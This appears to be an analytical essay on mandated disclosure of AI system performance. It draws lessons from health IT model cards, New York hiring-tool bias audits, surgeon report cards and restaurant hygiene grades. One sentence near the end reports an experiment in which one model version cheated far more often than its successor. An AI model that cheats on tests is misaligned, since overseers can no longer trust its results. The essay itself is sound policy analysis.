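In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed to drop its model card requirement. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC announced the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the agency removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 it had wanted to remove. The rule still eliminated the model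 cards and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Both requirements will have lasted just under two years.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety falls under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion in total, but not all of that comes from removing the model cards.

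The point about clinicians is plausible, because an average helps little with a single alert. But most commenters on the proposal opposed dropping the cards, and some said the cards were meant for the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety. If so, how often clinicians opened them is a poor measure of the cards' value. The critics' case is also incomplete, since Nonalgorithmic supports their position but gives no example of a hospital that rejected or replaced a tool because of information in a card.

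The FDA can only partly replace the cards, because it doesn't review many of the tools in health-record software as medical devices. It usually publishes a summary for a device it clears, but many AI devices have not gone through a trial whose results the summary could include, as Babic, Gerke and colleagues noted in 2021.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its vendor contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small hospital that has to accept the vendor's standard terms may not. The small hospital is also less likely to have statisticians who could test the tool.

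### Figures that came out through a lawsuit

Data on a system's performance in use can reveal more than its developer's test results. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot called WISeR in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and released a second set in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that clinicians' review raised the share to 84%. The reviewers therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38).

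This shows how much the patients in Texas depended on human review, which a score from the developer's own test would not show. That dependence matters more because the companies earn part of their fee from the savings on denied treatments. The figure is not exactly an error rate, because a system may be right to pass a doubtful request to a person.

The records also showed that the government had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The government had not announced these demands. It was collecting useful information about the pilot, and if it had been required to publish that information, the public would not have needed a lawsuit to get it.

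### What the makers of large models disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and similar products, on what they disclose. Its first edition, in 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*). The average score was 37 out of 100.

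That score is a baseline from before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied, so it doesn't describe what companies disclose today. A developer can earn credit for publishing an evaluation whether the results are good or bad, so a buyer can't use the index to find the more accurate model. The indicators also cover far more than performance, including ten on training data.

Bommasani and colleagues looked at social media companies to see how voluntary reporting develops. These companies began publishing transparency reports around 2010, on topics such as government requests to remove content. Each company chose what to count and how, so readers could rarely compare platforms, and outsiders rarely had enough access to check the figures. New voluntary reporting by the major platforms fell steeply after 2021, and X stopped updating its transparency page.

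The EU's Digital Services Act made transparency reports compulsory for the largest platforms. X reported having more than 2,000 content moderators whose primary language was English, but no more than two each for Dutch, Polish and several other languages. A company would be unlikely to volunteer these figures, and readers can understand them without statistical training.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that someone other than the company should choose the indicators, and that reports should follow a standard format, explain their methods and appear in a predictable place. New York's law meets the first condition reasonably well, since it prescribes a formula. But 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible under the legal definition. Auditors had different interpretations of which group to compare the others with.

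### Drafting, enforcement and usefulness

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a disclosure law can fail. It may require information that can't serve its purpose, it may not be enforced, or accurate information may reach people and change nothing. The paper studies laws on training data, such as California's AB 2013, but one of its examples also applies to accuracy figures. To check a benchmark score for data leakage, outsiders would need a way to ask whether a particular test question was in the training data, and no current policy requires developers to provide one. A law that required only the score could therefore leave outsiders with a figure they can't properly interpret.

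New York's law has all three faults, and the drafting probably does the most harm. An employer can escape the law by giving a tool's score slightly less weight, and even perfect inspection would not change that. The city could cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants and require employers that use none to declare it. Failing to declare would then be a violation, and an inspector could prove that a declaration was false. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers also send their audits to the enforcing agency, which would publish them in one place in a standard format, with the tool's version number.

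The 17 potential violations that the Comptroller found show that better enforcement would help with the audits employers already publish. AB 2013 may be harder to enforce because it doesn't assign enforcement to a particular agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state to rely on its unfair competition law, which carries civil penalties of at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that discloses its use of copyrighted books may also be easier to sue. New York employers face a similar choice between a modest fine for not disclosing and a possibly expensive lawsuit over what they disclose.

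The third fault is the hardest to repair in New York, because applicants can do little with the audits. If a woman finds an audit that lists an impact ratio of 0.6 for her group, she can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because she has a disability. She can apply elsewhere, but the next employer may use the same tool or publish nothing. Employers also don't have to disclose how biased their human recruiters are, so she can't tell whether avoiding the tool would improve her chances. Wright and colleagues found that none of the reports contained enough explanation to guide an applicant's decision.

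Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can analyse them for the public. This has happened to some extent in New York, where the city's own review relied on lists that outside researchers had made. A hospital's purchasing team is in a stronger position than a job applicant because it can refuse to buy a tool or demand a trial first. HTI-1 has therefore provided figures to people who could act on them, but it is ending before researchers have shown whether they did.

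None of these studies shows that applicants, employers or hospitals chose better systems because of published figures. Wright and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced or increased discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues compared the 13 pairs of reports from 2023 and 2024, but the reports often left out the tool's version number and differed in which years' data they used. A better ratio in the second year could mean the vendor had improved the tool, or only that the auditor had used different data.

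One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. No audit compares those tools with the recruiters who now make the decisions, so nobody knows whether the employer's New York applicants are better off without the tools.

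## Quality disclosure in medicine, food and other markets

Governments have published quality scores for hospitals, restaurants and schools for decades, and economists have studied their effects. Buyers often responded to the scores, and some sellers improved. But surgeons in two US states avoided very ill patients. The best-known health benefit attributed to the scores, a fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles, was probably due to the end of a salmonella outbreak.

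### Why sellers might disclose without a law

Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that mandates are needed. Suppose five companies sell screening tools that find 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of cases, and hospitals will pay $1,000 for each percentage point. If nobody publishes a figure, hospitals pay $70,000 for any of the tools, the value of an average one. The makers of the two best tools can charge more by publishing verified results. Hospitals then know that the remaining tools average only 60%, so the maker of the 70% tool gains by publishing too, and after that the maker of the 60% tool. Only the maker of the 50% tool gains nothing by publishing, and hospitals can infer its score because it hasn't published.

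Economists call this process unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists the assumptions behind it. Among other things, disclosure must be free, sellers must know their own quality, and buyers must value every improvement and treat silence as a bad sign. If disclosure required a verified test that costs $12,000, the makers of the two best tools would still publish. The maker of the 70% tool would gain only $10,000 by joining them, so it would stay silent, as would the makers of the two worse tools.

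A failed assumption doesn't always justify a mandate. Dranove and Jin cite a result by Jovanovic that compulsory disclosure is wasteful when cost is the only obstacle. In this example, a mandate would make three companies spend $36,000 on tests, perhaps without improving any tool. The case for a mandate is stronger when buyers draw the wrong conclusion from nondisclosure. If hospitals always assume that a tool without published results finds 70% of cases, the makers of the two worst tools can keep charging $70,000, and a mandate would stop hospitals from overpaying.

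Shoppers seem to have made this mistake with salad dressing. Before US law required nutrition labels, many makers of higher-fat dressings left out the fat content, although it was cheap to report. The dressings that omitted it varied widely in fat, and the fattiest lost sales once their makers had to disclose the fat content.

A mandate can also discourage sellers from studying their own products. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects may run fewer studies of them. Similarly, an AI provider that had to publish whatever it found might avoid measuring its system's accuracy for different ethnic groups, unless the law also required the measurement.

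### Surgeon report cards

In December 1990, New York State began publishing how many patients died after coronary bypass surgery at each hospital, and it added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. A raw death rate would penalise hospitals that treat sicker patients, so both states adjusted for how ill the patients were. Medicare's formula for heart attack deaths shows how such an adjustment can work:

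adjusted rate = (actual death rate / expected death rate) × national death rate

If the national death rate is 10%, a hospital where 12% of patients died, when a statistical model predicted 15%, gets an adjusted rate of 8%. A hospital where 8% died, when the model predicted 6%, gets an adjusted rate of 13.3%.

Risk adjustment can use only what is in the records, but a surgeon who examines a patient knows more. Suppose she operates on 80 patients who each have a 2% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 12% risk, and the two groups look the same in the records. On average, four of the 100 die. If she replaces ten of the higher-risk patients with lower-risk ones, the average falls to three, and her score improves even though her skill hasn't changed.

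*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether this happened by comparing New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994, using Medicare records of elderly patients. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, so a study of bypass patients alone could mistake a change in patients for a change in care. The researchers therefore also followed about 1.8 million people who had heart attacks, since people usually go to hospital in an emergency regardless of the report cards. They measured how ill people had been by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

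By this measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% less ill relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients did not. Surgeons performed more bypass operations on heart attack patients, but the increase was limited to the healthier ones. Among patients who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, the readmission rate for heart failure rose by about two percentage points; the average rate for all heart attack patients was 9.4%. Deaths in this sicker group rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in another.

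The report cards also had a benefit. Teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for good hospitals, took on more of the severely ill heart attack patients. But total hospital spending rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Earlier studies had credited New York's report cards with a dramatic improvement in care. Dranove and colleagues found a similar improvement when they looked only at people who had the operation, whose death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point, but they attribute this drop to surgeons choosing healthier patients. In a survey the paper cites, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

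The longer-term effect on deaths is less clear. The data covered at most the first four years, too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to invest much in better care. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better quality when report cards were public. If so, the harm to patients surgeons turned away has to be weighed against better care for those they accepted.

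Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, not just those who had an operation, so surgeons would gain less by choosing patients. A regulator could apply the same idea to an AI screening tool that rejects unclear images, by counting ill patients as missed cases when the tool rejects their images. The provider then couldn't raise the tool's sensitivity by making it reject more of the difficult ones.

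### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more out of 100. Inspectors had long given these scores, but customers rarely saw them.

Jin and Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that restaurant hygiene grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene before the grades were introduced. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%. Some of the increase in scores probably came from lenient scoring, because an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Jin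 and Leslie think inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short of an A.

The finding that illness fell became very influential. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grades, and that people cited the finding in 61% of the debates they identified. But with more years of data, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades began. The main source appeared to be a single large egg ranch. Jin and Leslie's hospital data started in 1995, after the outbreak had peaked in Los Angeles, so it captured only the decline.

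The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people in Los Angeles, which introduced grades in January 1998, and in neighbouring Orange County, which never did.

| | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then applied the original statistical method to the other counties of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an equally large "effect", although none of those counties had changed its policy that year.

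Jin and Leslie (2019) replied under the same title that illness in Los Angeles had still clearly fallen compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the fall did not differ significantly from the fall in the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of the grades might have spread to neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that inspectors visited each of Los Angeles's more than 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year, so any benefit should have built up gradually and reached Los Angeles first. Instead, the apparent effect reached full strength across the whole region within three months. The outbreak is the better explanation, because it also accounts for the decline before 1998.

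Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. So as far as anyone knows, the grades influenced customers and gave restaurants a reason to seek better scores, but there is little evidence that fewer people fell ill. New York City may have done better. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study that linked the city's grades to fewer infections than in the rest of the state. This study also compares one city with its surroundings, so a regional outbreak could distort its results in the same way.

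The reliability of grades also depends on the inspections behind them. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that outsiders can check how well a grading scheme works. The equivalent for an AI system would be publishing the result for each test case, with personal details removed, as well as the overall accuracy.

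### Effects on buyers and sellers elsewhere

Dranove and Jin found that published scores affect buyers mainly when they are easy to understand and differ from what buyers already believed. Even then, few people may act on them. When the US government published ratings of health plans, only 0.7% of retired federal employees changed plans because of them. The information was worth an estimated $160 a year to each person whose choice it changed, but $1.11 averaged over everyone.

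Sellers sometimes responded more than buyers did. In Massachusetts, larger water suppliers that had to mail customers contamination reports reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Households usually can't switch suppliers, so embarrassment or political pressure probably mattered more than the fear of losing customers. American state laws that held schools accountable for test results raised pupils' scores, but publishing school report cards alone made no difference.

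Sellers can also neglect whatever the scores leave out. After the US government began publishing some measures of nursing-home quality, homes got worse on the unpublished measures and did not significantly improve on the published ones. In Chicago, serious cheating by teachers or administrators on standardised tests occurred in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and became more frequent after the results began to have consequences for schools. Dranove and Jin concluded that researchers had reached no consensus on whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh its drawbacks.

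### Whether mandated disclosure usually fails

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue in *Full Disclosure* (2007) that disclosure works when it fits into the routines of both users and disclosing organisations. Users need to come across the information while they are deciding, and the organisations need to notice how users react and have a reason to respond. The Los Angeles grades were their model case, because diners saw the card at the door and owners saw its effect on revenue. The salmonella data undermine the evidence for a health benefit, but not the evidence that diners and owners responded.

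Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that people face far more disclosures than they can read, and often lack the knowledge to use the ones they do read. They doubt that simpler wording can solve this, because many of the decisions are complicated. According to Ho and colleagues, Ben-Shahar and Schneider once accepted the Los Angeles grades as an example of effective simplification, but later doubted the 20% fall in illness.

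One reply is that disclosure can help people who never read the scores. Dranove and Jin note that it may drive out poor sellers or push others to improve, which helps every customer. The Massachusetts water reports seem to have worked this way. The reply fails when sellers raise their scores without raising quality, as some surgeons did. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism also applies fully to a job applicant who has to find and interpret a bias audit herself.

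Simple grades work best when everyone wants the same thing. Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the Los Angeles study, made this point about health insurers (Stanford GSB, 2005). Some customers want the cheapest plan and others want the best care at any price, so a single grade would mean different things to them. A single grade for a melanoma detector would have the same problem, because clinics differ in how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one missed cancer.

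### How far the lessons apply to AI

Many buyers of AI systems are organisations, which should make unraveling more likely than it was among people buying salad dressing. A hospital can ask every vendor for its tool's sensitivity and treat a refusal as a warning. But unraveling also requires buyers to care about the quality in question. A benefits agency gains when its detector catches fraud, while false alarms mostly harm honest claimants. The agency may pay little extra for a detector that raises fewer false alarms, so vendors have little reason to publish the false alarm rate. This is a stronger argument for a mandate than buyers' ignorance, and it applies most clearly to errors that harm people outside the sale, such as a higher rate of false alarms for claimants born abroad.

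Unlike diners, who can avoid a restaurant with a C in its window, those claimants can't take their claims to another agency. The water reports suggest that publication can still help people who have no choice, but the school results suggest that it is safer to attach consequences to the figures. A law could require the agency to suspend its detector if it flags more than a set share of honest claimants. Someone independent would have to measure that share, or the agency would face the same temptation as the Chicago teachers.

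AI systems also change faster than surgeons do. New York's first report cards described operations from the previous year, which was reasonable because a surgeon's skill rarely changes much in a year. But a provider can replace a model overnight, and the new version may behave quite differently. In peralice's small experiment, for instance, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often than Fable 5.1. A published figure therefore has to name the model version, and the provider has to test again after any significant update.

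Retesting software is easier than reassessing a surgeon or a school. A typical American school has fewer than 100 pupils in each year group, so the margin of error on its average test score is about as wide as the gap between schools at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A software provider can quickly run a new version of a screening tool on thousands of stored scans, although an outside body would have to keep adding unseen scans to prevent the provider from tuning the tool to the test.
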